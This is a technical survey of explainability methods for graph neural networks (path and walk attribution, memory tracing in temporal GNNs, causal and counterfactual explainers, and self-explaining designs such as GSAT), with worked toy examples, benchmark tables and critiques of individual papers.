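Suppose a GNN learns a separate weight for each type of edge. Node E has the value 2 and can reach node H in two layers through either F or G.

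| Path | Weight, layer 1 | Weight, layer 2 | Product | Contribution to H's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E to F to H | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| E to G to H | 2 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

The derivative is 3 − 2 = 1, and H's score is 2. An explainer that scored only nodes would give E a contribution of 2 and hide two larger effects that nearly cancel.

The contribution of an edge's copy in one layer is the sum of the contributions of all paths that use it. For the edge from $i$ to $j$ in layer $\ell$, this is

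$$C^{(\ell)}(i,j) = g_j^{(\ell)}\; d^{(\ell)}_{i\to j}\; h_i^{(\ell-1)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$ is node $i$'s state before layer $\ell$, and $g_j^{(\ell)}$ is the rate at which the score responds to node $j$'s state after that layer. The contributions within any one layer add up to the full score. He and colleagues also prove that, in a linear GNN, blocking a copy changes the score by exactly its contribution. This holds only if the layers are kept separate. In the three-node line A–B–C, the gradient for the whole link A–B is 10, but deleting the link lowers A's score by 9. The gradient is larger because it counts the path from A to B and back twice, once for each time the path uses the link.

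Nonlinear layers break the equivalence even for single copies. If H applies ReLU to its total, blocking the message from F leaves −4, which ReLU turns into 0. The output falls by 2, from 2 to 0, but the gradient method gives that message a score of 6. He and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every ReLU unit is active at random, independently and with the same probability, so that the network behaves linearly on average. This assumption is not literally true, because whether a real unit is active depends on its inputs. Even so, in a trained four-layer network, layerwise gradients and layerwise deletion gave very similar scores in every layer.

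The maximum that node 1 computes on the line is a harder case. In both models, the gradient is 7 for the layer-1 message from node 2 to node 1 and 0 for every other message. Layerwise gradients therefore cannot distinguish the models, even though they use the network's internals. Blocking that layer-1 message, however, lowers the output by 3 in the two-source model and by 7 in the one-source model.

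### Relevance for whole walks

GNN-LRP scores complete paths, which Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, call walks. It adapts a decomposition method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For a GCN, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k\in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\ldots}$$

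Here $J$, $K$ and $L$ are nodes in consecutive layers, $j$ and $k$ are neurons inside $J$ and $K$, $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the edge. The fraction is neuron $j$'s share of everything neuron $k$ received. Ordinary LRP adds up the relevance arriving from all nodes before moving to the next layer. GNN-LRP keeps the sequence $KL\ldots$ fixed, so each final score belongs to one walk.

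The modified weight is $w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma\max(0, w)$, where the user chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, the two walks from E to H get scores of 6 and −4, which equal their contributions. With $\gamma = 1$, positive weights count double, so the messages from F and G enter the fraction as 12 and −4. F's walk gets 12/8 of the score of 2, which is 3, and G's gets −1. The total is still 2, but the individual scores no longer equal the amounts by which blocking each path would change the output. Schnake and colleagues accept this because a positive $\gamma$ makes explanations of deep networks less noisy.

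They tested the method by adding or removing nodes in the order that the explanations suggested. When adding nodes, a good explanation makes the output rise quickly. When removing them, it keeps the output close to the original for as long as possible. The table gives the average over the whole sequence:

| Network and data | Task | GNN-LRP | GNNExplainer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, artificial graphs | Adding (higher is better) | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
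| GIN, artificial graphs | Removing (lower is better) | 2.85 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Spectral network, artificial graphs | Adding | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| Spectral network, artificial graphs | Removing | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.77 |
| GCN, sentiment of sentences | Adding | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| GCN, sentiment of sentences | Removing | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |

GNN-LRP was best or joint best in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven networks, though its lead over GNNExplainer was often small. The exception was adding nodes in the sentiment task. These tests support using walk scores to predict which groups of nodes matter. They do not check the order of the steps within a walk, because removing a node removes every walk through it in every layer.

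### Finding the strongest paths

The number of walks grows quickly with depth. If every node has four neighbours and can also keep its own value, 25 walks lead to one node's prediction in a two-layer network, 625 with four layers and 3,125 with five. The original GNN-LRP needs a forward and a backward pass for each walk. Schnake and colleagues suggest stopping early on walks whose relevance is already low, or starting with groups of nodes and splitting only the relevant groups.

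*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) introduces a direct search for the most relevant walks, which takes time that grows polynomially with depth instead of exponentially. The search is exact for walks between individual neurons and approximate for walks between nodes. The approximation, called AMP-ave, averages over the numbers in a node's state at each step. Suppose a message puts 4 in the first position of the state and 0 in the second, and the next node uses only the second position. The true contribution is 0, but the average is 2, so the search may follow a walk that contributed nothing.

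He and colleagues keep the numbers separate until the end. Because the computation graph has no cycles, their search can work through the layers in order and extend the best partial paths. They tested it on the infection task with a four-layer network. On nodes with a single correct path, it recovered 99.07% of the paths exactly, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Both methods took about eight seconds.

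This is unusually direct evidence that an explainer can recover a path, because the label depends on the whole path and the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the path in every layer.

He and colleagues state that their search always finds the strongest path between nodes, but this probably holds only under an extra condition. The running time they give allows for roughly one matrix multiplication per edge in each layer, so the search cannot keep every partial path. If one path reaches a node with the state (3, 0) and another with (0, 2), either could end up stronger, depending on which number later layers use. Keeping only the strongest partial path is safe when each node holds a single positive number and all weights are positive, but not in general.

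Even a correct list of paths can be hard to read. One of the five paths in the three-node line goes from A to B and back to A, which means little to most users. In a deep network, the strongest path may account for only a small part of the score. Schnake and colleagues point out that path scores can be added up into scores for nodes, edges or larger shapes such as rings. But adding them up by edge discards the layer information that made the paths worth computing.

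### Removing messages and flows

GraphMask uses a small network to decide, separately for each message in each layer, whether the GNN needs it. If not, GraphMask replaces the message with a learned constant. The small network is trained to drop as many messages as possible while preserving the GNN's prediction.

That goal can still produce the same explanation for different models. On the line with values 7 and 4, the message carrying the 7 is enough to preserve the output, so GraphMask can drop node 3's message in the two-source model and keep exactly what it would keep in the one-source model. He and colleagues similarly built a version of GNNExplainer with a separate mask for each layer, and found that its masks closely resembled the positive gradients. Such masks are useful for summarising positive evidence, but on the line the positive gradients are identical for both models.

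GraphMask has had mixed results in tests. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, it beat random edges on only two of the four datasets listed earlier. It also ranked edges worse than GNNExplainer did for node classification in Nerini and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. That benchmark removes whole edges, so its scores don't reflect whether a method places a message in the right layer.

Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) use a road junction in *FlowX* to explain why they score whole paths, which they call message flows. Traffic enters from two roads and leaves by two others. An edge explanation might show that all four roads contribute to a jam, but a planner who wants to build an overpass needs to know which incoming road feeds which outgoing one. Two sets of flows can use the same edges but have opposite implications for construction.

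FlowX draws on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among the players who produced it. A player's share is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over all orders in which the players could arrive. Here the flows are the players and the network's prediction is the result. On the line, the relevant flows are the ones that bring node 2's value and node 3's value to node 1:

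| Flow | Effect of removing it first | Effect of removing it second | Shapley value, two-source model | Shapley value, one-source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2's value | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Node 3's value | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The "effect" columns describe the two-source model, where node 3 gets credit because its value would have mattered if node 2's had been missing. Exact Shapley values therefore distinguish the models here, which gradients and a minimal mask cannot do.

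FlowX can only approximate these values, because it is impossible to remove one flow without affecting others that use the same messages. It proceeds in four steps:

1. List the copies of all edges in all layers and put them in a random order.
2. Block them one after another, recording how much the prediction changes each time.
3. Divide each change equally among the flows that the latest block has cut off.
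4. Repeat with new random orders, usually 50 in total, and average the results.

A further training step adjusts how much weight FlowX gives to early and late removals. One version looks for flows whose removal changes the prediction, and another looks for flows that are enough to preserve it.

Gui and colleagues report that FlowX consistently outperformed earlier methods in both kinds of test. But to compare it with methods that score only edges, they converted all explanations into edge scores and measured fidelity. Those tests show that flow scores can produce good edge explanations, but not that the flows themselves are right. Artificial traffic data with planted flows provide a more relevant test.

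The growth in the number of paths also affects FlowX. With $|E|$ edges, $T$ layers and at most $d$ outgoing edges per node, a network has up to about $|E|\,d^{\,T-1}$ flows, and FlowX stores scores for each one. The experiments used networks with two or three layers.

### Tracing what a temporal GNN remembers

In an event-based temporal GNN, each node has a memory, a list of numbers summarising its history. When two nodes interact, the network computes a message for each node and uses it to update that node's memory. To make a prediction, the network combines a node's memory with information about its recent neighbours.

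*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two earlier explainers, TGNNExplainer and TempME, keep the final memories fixed while they test which events matter. These methods therefore cannot detect the influence of an old event that affects the prediction only through memory.

Some recent methods also work without tracing memory. TemGX, which Lu et al. (2026) introduced in *Training-Free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference*, looks for the parts of a changing graph that are responsible for an output. It needs no training and scores the parts by their influence through the graph's structure, discounted over time. Lu et al. report that it was effective and efficient compared with leading explainers. But structure and elapsed time are the same for the memory-at-1 and memory-at-3 models, so they do not reveal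 where a network stores a value. GRExplainer does not use stored values either. It trains a separate network to generate connected explanations and judges them by the model's predictions.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*, extend the idea behind GNN-LRP to networks with memory. For each event, their event relevance (ER) adds the relevance of all paths through the messages by which the event updated memories to the relevance it receives directly when the network makes its prediction. They also tested ER-Emb, a version without the memory paths, and comparing the two shows how much those paths add.

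One test simulated a disease among 500 people. An encounter between a sick and a healthy person passed on the infection with probability 0.1 if both wore masks and 0.9 otherwise. Explainers had to find a chain of encounters from an initially infected person to the person whose infection the network predicted. A second test used 468,558 real political events, such as one government threatening another, and measured how well the explanations anticipated the effects of removing or adding events. Higher scores are better in every column:

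| Method | Infection, chain found | Political events, removing | Political events, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 0.844 | 0.098 | 0.173 |
| ER-Emb (no memory paths) | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.174 |
| Occlusion | 0.352 | too slow | too slow |
| Gradient×Input | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| TGNNExplainer | 0.055 | −0.021 | 0.077 |

Tracing memory made a very large difference on the simulated disease. On the political events, ER and ER-Emb scored almost the same, so tracing memory contributed little to the advantage over TGNNExplainer there. Gradient×Input did better than either when adding events. The real data therefore support ER as an attribution method, but not the claim that it works because it traces memory.

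Access to memory was not enough in the infection test either. Xiong and colleagues (2026) adapted TGNNExplainer so that removing an event also changed the memories, and its score fell from 0.055 to 0.021. It still had to find the right combination of events among a very large number. ER's scores for single events sometimes missed part of a chain. In one example, ER gave a necessary encounter a negative score, but when they scored sets of three events by the paths that passed through all three, the correct chain ranked first.

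Occlusion, which removes one event at a time, can miss important events when either of two patterns is enough to produce the prediction. In a test on artificial social networks, the GNN had to detect whether a graph contained an attacker, represented by a house-shaped pattern that formed within seven time steps. Occlusion did about as well as ER when there was one attacker. When there were two, removing an event from one left the other intact, so the prediction might not change. Averaged over graphs with one and two attackers, 87.4% of the events that ER ranked highest belonged to attackers, compared with 71.4% for occlusion.

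ER took about 20 minutes to explain a prediction on the political data, while TGNNExplainer's search took about 10 seconds. Occlusion would have needed about 325 days, because it runs the network again for every event.

Liu and colleagues' method, MemExplainer, also works backwards through memory. It first divides the prediction among recent events and the current memories. It then builds a backtracking tree for each memory, with the memory at the time of the prediction as the root. The first branches lead to the latest event that updated the memory and to the earlier memories of the two nodes involved. Those memories branch in the same way until the tree reaches the start of the history or a set maximum depth. Liu and colleagues prove that the contributions of all events add up to the network's output before its conversion to a probability.

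A correct total does not guarantee correct shares. On the line, giving node 2 all 7 points and giving the two nodes 5 and 2 both add up to the right output. MemExplainer's rule for a common type of memory, the gated recurrent unit, also leaves out one kind of influence. Such a unit computes its new memory as

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\,s_{\text{old}} + g\,\tilde{s}$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is a proposed replacement and $g$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The rule divides credit between the old memory and the replacement according to their shares of the sum. If an event's message sets the gate to 0 and so preserves the old memory, the event gets no credit for doing so.

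MemExplainer had better fidelity than all the earlier explainers on nine datasets, with tasks ranging from predicting interactions to recognising human movements in video. Its lead over the second-best explainer was statistically significant in about three quarters of the comparisons. Part of the advantage may arise because MemExplainer selects events to minimise an estimate of the same divergence that one of the two fidelity scores measures. The scores also depend on running the network on the selected events alone, which may be unlike any history in its training data.

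Deeper trees did not always improve fidelity. On two datasets, it improved at first and then worsened with depth, and on two others shallow trees worked best. The number of branches can double with each level, although a tree of depth 10 still took at most six seconds. For larger graphs, Liu and colleagues suggest pruning branches with little relevance.

MemExplainer reports a list of important events, which omits some of what the tree contains. For both memory models, such a list could correctly include node 3's reading of 8. Only the tree's intermediate steps show whether the 8 was stored at node 1 or node 3, so an engineer who wants to erase it also needs to see the tree.

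## Explainers that look for causes

Causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, exists largely because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) describes three levels of causal knowledge: association (which things occur together), intervention (what happens when someone changes one of them) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in the same case otherwise). With a trained GNN, anyone can make the comparison that is impossible with a patient, by running the network on the same graph with and without an edge. Explainers described as causal or counterfactual use such comparisons in different ways, and "causal" means something different in each.

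The three-node line A–B–C is enough to compare the definitions. Its two links can be present in four combinations:

| Links present | A's score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 10 | 0.88 |
| A–B only | 6 | 0.12 |
| B–C only | 1 | 0.001 |
| None | 1 | 0.001 |

### Deleting or adding an edge

Gem, the method that Lin, Lan and Li (2021) introduced in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, borrows its definition from the economist Clive Granger. In Granger's sense, one variable causes another if knowing the first improves predictions of the second. Gem scores an edge $e$ by how much the network's error grows without it:

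$$\Delta_e = \mathcal{L}(y, f(G \setminus e)) - \mathcal{L}(y, f(G))$$

Here $f$ is the GNN, $G$ is the graph, $y$ is the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss function used to train the GNN. If A's true label is "positive", the loss is 0.13 with both links, 2.13 without B–C and 7.00 without A–B. A–B therefore scores 6.87 and B–C scores 2.00.

Gem keeps the highest-scoring edges and, for tasks such as finding chemical groups, requires them to be connected. It then trains a second network to reproduce these selections, so Gem can explain new graphs without testing every edge. Lin and colleagues report that this made explanations up to 110 times faster than the alternatives.

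Using the true label matters when the GNN is wrong. If A's true label is negative, both links increase the error, and their scores become −2.13 for A–B and −2.00 for B–C. A–B therefore ranks last, although it contributed most to the wrong prediction.

Behnam and Wang object that Granger causality shows only that one variable helps to predict another, not that one causes the other. That is a fair criticism of Granger's test on observed data, but Gem intervenes by deleting an edge and rerunning the network. Gem's more serious weakness is that, like occlusion, it tests each edge separately.

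RC-Explainer, the method in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, addresses this by building the explanation one edge at a time, measuring each edge's effect given the edges already chosen. In the line example, adding B–C to an empty graph does not change the probability, but adding it after A–B raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.88. In a real molecule, the predicted probability of "mutagenic" was 0.72 with only one nitrogen–oxygen bond of a nitro group and 0.95 with both. Fragments this small are out of distribution, though, so these probabilities may be unreliable.

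### The smallest change that flips the prediction

Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change to the graph that flips the prediction, rather than scoring each edge. On the line A–B–C, deleting either edge flips the prediction, so both are equally good answers, although Gem ranks A–B well above B–C.

Early methods of this kind, including CF-GNNExplainer, only remove edges, as Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. If the line starts with A–B alone, A's label is "negative" and removing the link leaves it negative, so these methods find no counterfactual. Adding B–C would flip the label. Likewise, a bank customer who was refused and wants to know what would get them approved may need to hear about a missing connection.

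Villia and colleagues' method, DR-CFGNN, can both delete and add edges. It finds the subgraph that supports the current prediction and deletes some of its edges. A separate network, trained to predict missing links, then proposes edges typical of the desired class, and the method keeps the combinations of changes that flip the prediction. Users can make the suggestions more realistic by ruling out impossible edges during training, such as chemical bonds that cannot exist. Even so, making a realistic change in the world may not have the predicted effect.

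### Parts that are necessary and sufficient

Fidelity scores measure necessity and sufficiency separately. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, use a single quantity from causal inference instead. For an explanation $\xi$ and a predicted label $\hat y$, it is

$$\mathrm{PNS}(\xi) = P\left(Y_{\xi^c} \neq \hat y,\; Y_{\xi} = \hat y\right)$$

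where $Y_\xi$ is the prediction when the explanation is present and $Y_{\xi^c}$ is the prediction when it is not. PNS is the probability that the label appears with the explanation and disappears without it.

This joint probability is itself unidentifiable in general. If the label appears with the explanation in 70% of cases and disappears without it in 60%, both could be true in anything from 30% to 60% of cases. Cai and colleagues therefore maximise the lower bound, here 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. For an explanation made of edges $E'$, the bound becomes

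$$\max\left\{0,\; f(E') - \mathbb{E}[f(\bar E')]\right\}$$

where $f$ gives the probability of the predicted label and $\bar E'$ is any other set of the graph's edges, with all sets equally likely.

| Explanation | Probability with these links only | Average over the other three combinations | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both links | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

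Unlike Gem, NSEG gives neither link any credit on its own. The whole graph again scores highest, and NSEG needs the same kind of size penalty as GNNExplainer to keep its explanations small. The average also gives equal weight to every alternative set of edges, including many that look nothing like real graphs.

### How CXGNN works

CXGNN, Behnam and Wang's explainer, uses the most elaborate causal framework of these methods. It builds a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and outside influences. An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the fixed value $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

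The method has five steps:

1. Choose a reference node $v$ and take all nodes within two steps of it.
2. Create a variable for each node's label, which is 0 or 1. Add a random "node effect" for each node and a random "edge effect" for each link attached to $v$, to stand for unknown influences.
3. Build a trainable version of this model, called a neural causal model, in which small feed-forward networks turn the random effects into probabilities for the labels. Estimate $p(y_v)$, the probability of $v$'s label, by averaging over interventions on its neighbours.
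4. Train these networks to reproduce $v$'s known label, by minimising a cross-entropy loss.
5. Repeat this for every node, calculate each node's "expressivity", and return the subgraph around the node with the highest value.

The expressivity of a node is

$$\exp_v = \sum_{y_v} y_v\, p(y_v)$$

Since the label is 0 or 1, this is just the probability that the label is 1.

Behnam and Wang illustrate the method on a graph with links A–B, A–C and B–D. The scores are 0.241 for A, 0.235 for B, 0.182 for C and 0.130 for D, so the method selects the subgraph around A. But they had chosen A as the reference node and assigned it the value 1, and its score is only 0.006 higher than B's.

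The example also contains an error in the step meant to separate causation from association. The paper calculates the probability that A is 1 under $do(C=1)$ as 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.58. The 0.33 comes from cases in which C is 0, which the intervention excludes.

A larger problem is that neither of the paper's two algorithms runs the GNN. The interventions in step 3 take place inside the newly trained causal model. On the line A–B–C, the calculation would not use the nodes' values of 1, 2 and 4 or A's score of 10. Every node is within two steps of every other, so the published procedure would return the whole line whichever node scored highest.

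Behnam and Wang prove that a suitable causal model exists for any GNN and that a neural causal model can represent it. Neither proof guarantees that training on node labels and random numbers will find that causal model. Behnam and Wang also note that causal properties are provably impossible to recover from inputs and labels alone.

### CXGNN's exact matches

CXGNN returned the exact planted pattern more often than earlier explainers on five of six datasets of artificial graphs and tied on the sixth. RC-Explainer in this table is the method described above, not the similarly named RCExplainer in Kosan and colleagues' stability tests.

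| Planted pattern and base graph | CXGNN | Best earlier explainer |
|---|---|---|
| House, random graph | 100% | 100% (RC-Explainer) |
| Grid, random graph | 44.0% | 43.0% (OrphicX) |
| Six-node ring, random graph | 67.6% | 49.6% (RC-Explainer) |
| House, tree | 99.4% | 3.8% (PGM-Explainer) |
| Six-node ring, tree | 61.2% | 21.0% (OrphicX) |
| Grid, tree | 46.0% | 33.0% (OrphicX) |

These numbers are weak evidence that CXGNN explains GNNs. In the artificial datasets, a node is labeled 1 if it belongs to the planted pattern and 0 otherwise. CXGNN trains on these labels, so its training data already contains the pattern it is supposed to find. A program that returned every node with label 1 would match the pattern every time.

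The results for rings also conflict with the method. In a six-node ring, the node opposite the reference node is three steps away along the ring, so a two-step neighbourhood that stays within the ring can contain at most five of its nodes. An exact match is therefore impossible, yet the paper reports one for 67.6% of the rings on random graphs. It also reports that explanations on these graphs found an average of 83.33% of the ring nodes, or five sixths, as expected if every explanation missed the opposite node. Benzene rings also have six atoms, so the paper's exact-match rate of about 30% for real molecules cannot be right either. Perhaps the experiments used a different procedure from the published one.

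### Which impossibility proofs apply

Vu and Thai's theorems depend on the evidence an explainer collects, so a causal definition offers no protection against them.

| Explainer | Evidence from the GNN | Theorem that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gem, RC-Explainer | Outputs with edges removed | Second |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Outputs with edges removed | Second |
| NSEG, features only | Outputs with features weakened or set to zero | First |
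| NSEG, edges only | Outputs with edges weakened or removed | Second |
| NSEG, both | Outputs with both kinds of change | Third, for temporal GNNs |
| DR-CFGNN | Outputs with edges removed and added | None as stated |
| CXGNN | At most the predicted label | All three |

On the line 1–2–3 with the values 7 and 4, for example, Gem gives the link 2–3 a score of 0 whether or not node 3 sends its value. The theorem fixes the features, so it does not strictly cover Gem's second network, which learns from many graphs, and in some of them node 3 might have the larger value. But this network learns to copy selections that Gem made from deletions in each graph separately.

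On a static GNN, the version of NSEG that changes both edges and features can distinguish these two models because it can lower node 2's value.

Adding edges can also help. If an explainer adds a link between nodes 1 and 3, the two-source model adds their neighbours' values of 7 and 4 and outputs 11, while the one-source model still outputs 7. An explainer such as DR-CFGNN could run this test, although its link predictor might never propose that edge. Even with this test, it could not distinguish the network that sends its features in layer 1 from the one that sends them in layer 2, because the two give the same outputs on every graph.

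Cai and colleagues first write the GNN as a causal model with a variable for the nodes' states after each layer. These states include the missing evidence that would distinguish the two networks on the square, since node 1's state after the first layer differs between them. But NSEG deals only with how inputs affect outputs, so Cai and colleagues remove the hidden layers from the causal model before using it.

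### Retraining on the explanation

"Causal" can also refer to effects in the process that produced the data. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that a large change in the output after a deletion shows sensitivity to that deletion, but does not by itself establish a causal effect in that process. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, February 2026) proposes the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS), which is meant to test for such effects.

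The score assumes that each graph has a causal part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, whose relation to the label can change with circumstances. A network that relies on the causal part should then continue to work when the data shift. To score an explainer, the researchers:

1. Train an ordinary GNN and run the explainer on it, keeping the top 30% of nodes in each graph.
2. Find the connected pattern that occurs most often in these explanations, and mark every occurrence of it in the positive graphs.
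3. Train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes.
4. Test both GNNs on graphs that differ from the training data, for example in molecular weight.

The score is the percentage change in accuracy on the shifted data:

$$\mathrm{EGS}(E) = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\mathrm{GNN}^{E}_{\mathrm{EG}}) - \mathrm{Perf}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\mathrm{GNN}_{\mathrm{base}})}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(\mathrm{GNN}_{\mathrm{base}})} \times 100\%$$

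Here $\mathrm{GNN}^{E}_{\mathrm{EG}}$ is the network guided by explainer $E$, and $\mathrm{GNN}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the ordinary one. If guidance raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84, the EGS is 5%.

A faithful explanation can do badly on this test. Suppose a certain chemical group makes molecules toxic, but the toxic molecules in the training data usually also have a long carbon chain, and the network relies mainly on the chain. On shifted data, where chains are equally common in both classes, its accuracy is 0.60. A faithful explainer marks the chain, so the guided network relies on it even more and accuracy falls to 0.50, for an EGS of −17%. An unfaithful explainer that marks the toxic group instead might raise accuracy to 0.90, for an EGS of 50%.

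The experiment covered two artificial datasets, TRIANGLE and PENTAGON, and two sets of molecules. With four architectures, five training folds and many kinds of shift, it required training 11,200 models. The eight explainers were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GraphMask and five gradient methods.

The paper gives no overall ranking of the eight, only results for particular datasets and shifts. The main comparison, which used GAT networks, came out as follows:

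| Source of guidance | TRIANGLE, shift in number of triangles | MUTAG, shift in molecular weight |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct answer | Highest: 3.1% to 10.6% | Highest: 2.7% to 10.4% |
| Saliency, PGExplainer | Above zero on three of four splits | No separate ranking |
| Input×Gradient | No separate ranking | Below zero on two of four splits |
| Most explainers | Zero | Above zero, but well below the correct answer |

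The zeros on TRIANGLE came mostly from the scoring procedure. The most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Step 2 then marked every node, leaving nothing to penalise, and the guided network trained exactly like the ordinary one. An explainer could therefore score zero even if it had found the triangles in many individual graphs.

Input×Gradient got negative scores on this test, but in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark it ranked edges well by their effect on the network's output. The two studies used different data. Even on the same data, though, an explainer could do well on one test and badly on the other, because only Nerini and colleagues' test measures effects on the original network.

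The marked answers' success is less impressive because the researchers removed molecules whose labels disagreed with the marked groups, such as non-mutagenic molecules that contained one. In the remaining data, the groups therefore predict the label perfectly, so the test is closer to recognising chemical groups than to discovering what causes mutations. Even so, guidance by the correct answer reduced accuracy for GIN networks on two splits of the fluoride–carbonyl data.

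The reported scores are also probably too high, because the paper reports only the best result among the shifted test sets for each split. If guidance changed accuracy by −2%, 0% and 2% on three test sets, the reported EGS would be 2%. The largest gain, 10.6%, is for the TRIANGLE split with the most triangles per graph. On held-out graphs from that split, the guided networks had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.59, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary networks and 0.50 for guessing.

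Even without these problems, a high EGS would not prove causation. A harmless group that accompanies the toxic one at every molecular weight would predict the label equally well in all four weight ranges. Telling the two apart would require data in which they occur separately, or a laboratory experiment. None of the eight explainers was a causal or counterfactual method, so the study provides no evidence on whether Gem, NSEG or CXGNN finds causes in the world more often than a plain gradient does.

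## Networks built to explain themselves

An explainer that works on a finished network can misdescribe it, because the explanation and the prediction come from separate calculations. In a self-explaining GNN, the explanation is a step in the prediction:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ takes the graph $G$ as input, gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and selects a subgraph $R$ from the high-scoring parts. The classifier $g$ then predicts from $R$ alone. This restriction does not guarantee a faithful explanation, because the extractor processes the whole graph and its choice of $R$ can itself carry information from the rest of the graph.

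*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) questioned the guarantee that self-explaining networks give faithful explanations, and found limitations in several of these networks and in the scores used to judge them. Some self-explaining networks learn typical patterns for each class instead of selecting a subgraph. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these, ProtGNN and PGIB, and found that their patterns did not explain the classes well.

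### How GSAT selects a subgraph

GSAT, one of the most widely studied designs, trains the extractor and the classifier together. A node's score $p_u$ is the probability that GSAT keeps the node when it samples a subgraph. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{clf} + \lambda \sum_{u} D(p_u), \qquad D(p) = (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r} + p\ln\frac{p}{r}$$

The first term is the classification loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises every score that differs from a preset value $r$. If $r$ is 0.7, a node with a score of 0.7 adds nothing to the loss, while one with a score of 1 adds $0.36\lambda$. Raising a node's score from 0.7 to 1 therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the classification loss by more than $0.36\lambda$.

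GSAT gives an unimportant node a score of $r$ rather than 0, so the node still affects the classifier. In the version that Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, a node with a score of 0.7 sends its messages at 70% strength. The explanation usually included only nodes that scored above 0.9, so the classifier also received messages from nodes that the explanation left out.

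The same tests cover two other designs. SMGNN penalises the total of the scores and pushes each one towards 0 or 1. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes.

### Encoding the label in the choice of node

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the weakness with graphs of red and blue nodes. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, with no links to the rest. Because they are always present, they reveal nothing about the label. Yet the following network is always right:

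$$e(G) = \begin{cases}\text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue}\\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red}\end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R \text{ is green}\\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is violet}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Given three blue nodes and two red ones, the extractor compares the counts and selects the violet node. The classifier receives only that node and outputs 1, for "positive". The explanation is the violet node, although the network computed the label from the red and blue ones. A second network could use green for "positive" and violet for "negative", and make the same predictions with the opposite explanations.

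Theorem 1 generalises the example. An anchor set is a set of single nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. If the data contain an anchor set, an extractor can select the node $z_y$ whenever the correct label is $y$, and a classifier can map $z_y$ back to $y$. Azzolin and colleagues prove that this pair reaches the lowest possible expected loss, including any penalty on the explanation, for GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs (LRI, CAL and GMT-lin). The network is therefore as accurate as possible, and further training cannot lower its expected loss.

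The penalties for the graph with three blue and two red nodes show why. The graph has seven nodes in total, and $r$ is 0.3, the value used for GSAT on this task. If the classifier has learned what each selection means, the classification loss is zero in every row.

| Selected nodes | SMGNN's size penalty | GSAT's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violet node | $\lambda/7$ | $1.20\,\lambda$ |
| One blue node | $\lambda/7$ | $1.20\,\lambda$ |
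| All three blue nodes | $3\lambda/7$ | $3.61\,\lambda$ |
| All red and blue nodes | $5\lambda/7$ | $6.02\,\lambda$ |

The loss doesn't discourage choosing the violet node, though it doesn't favour it over a single blue one. It favours either one over the three blue nodes together, which would be a much better explanation because they guarantee a positive label whatever happens to the two red nodes.

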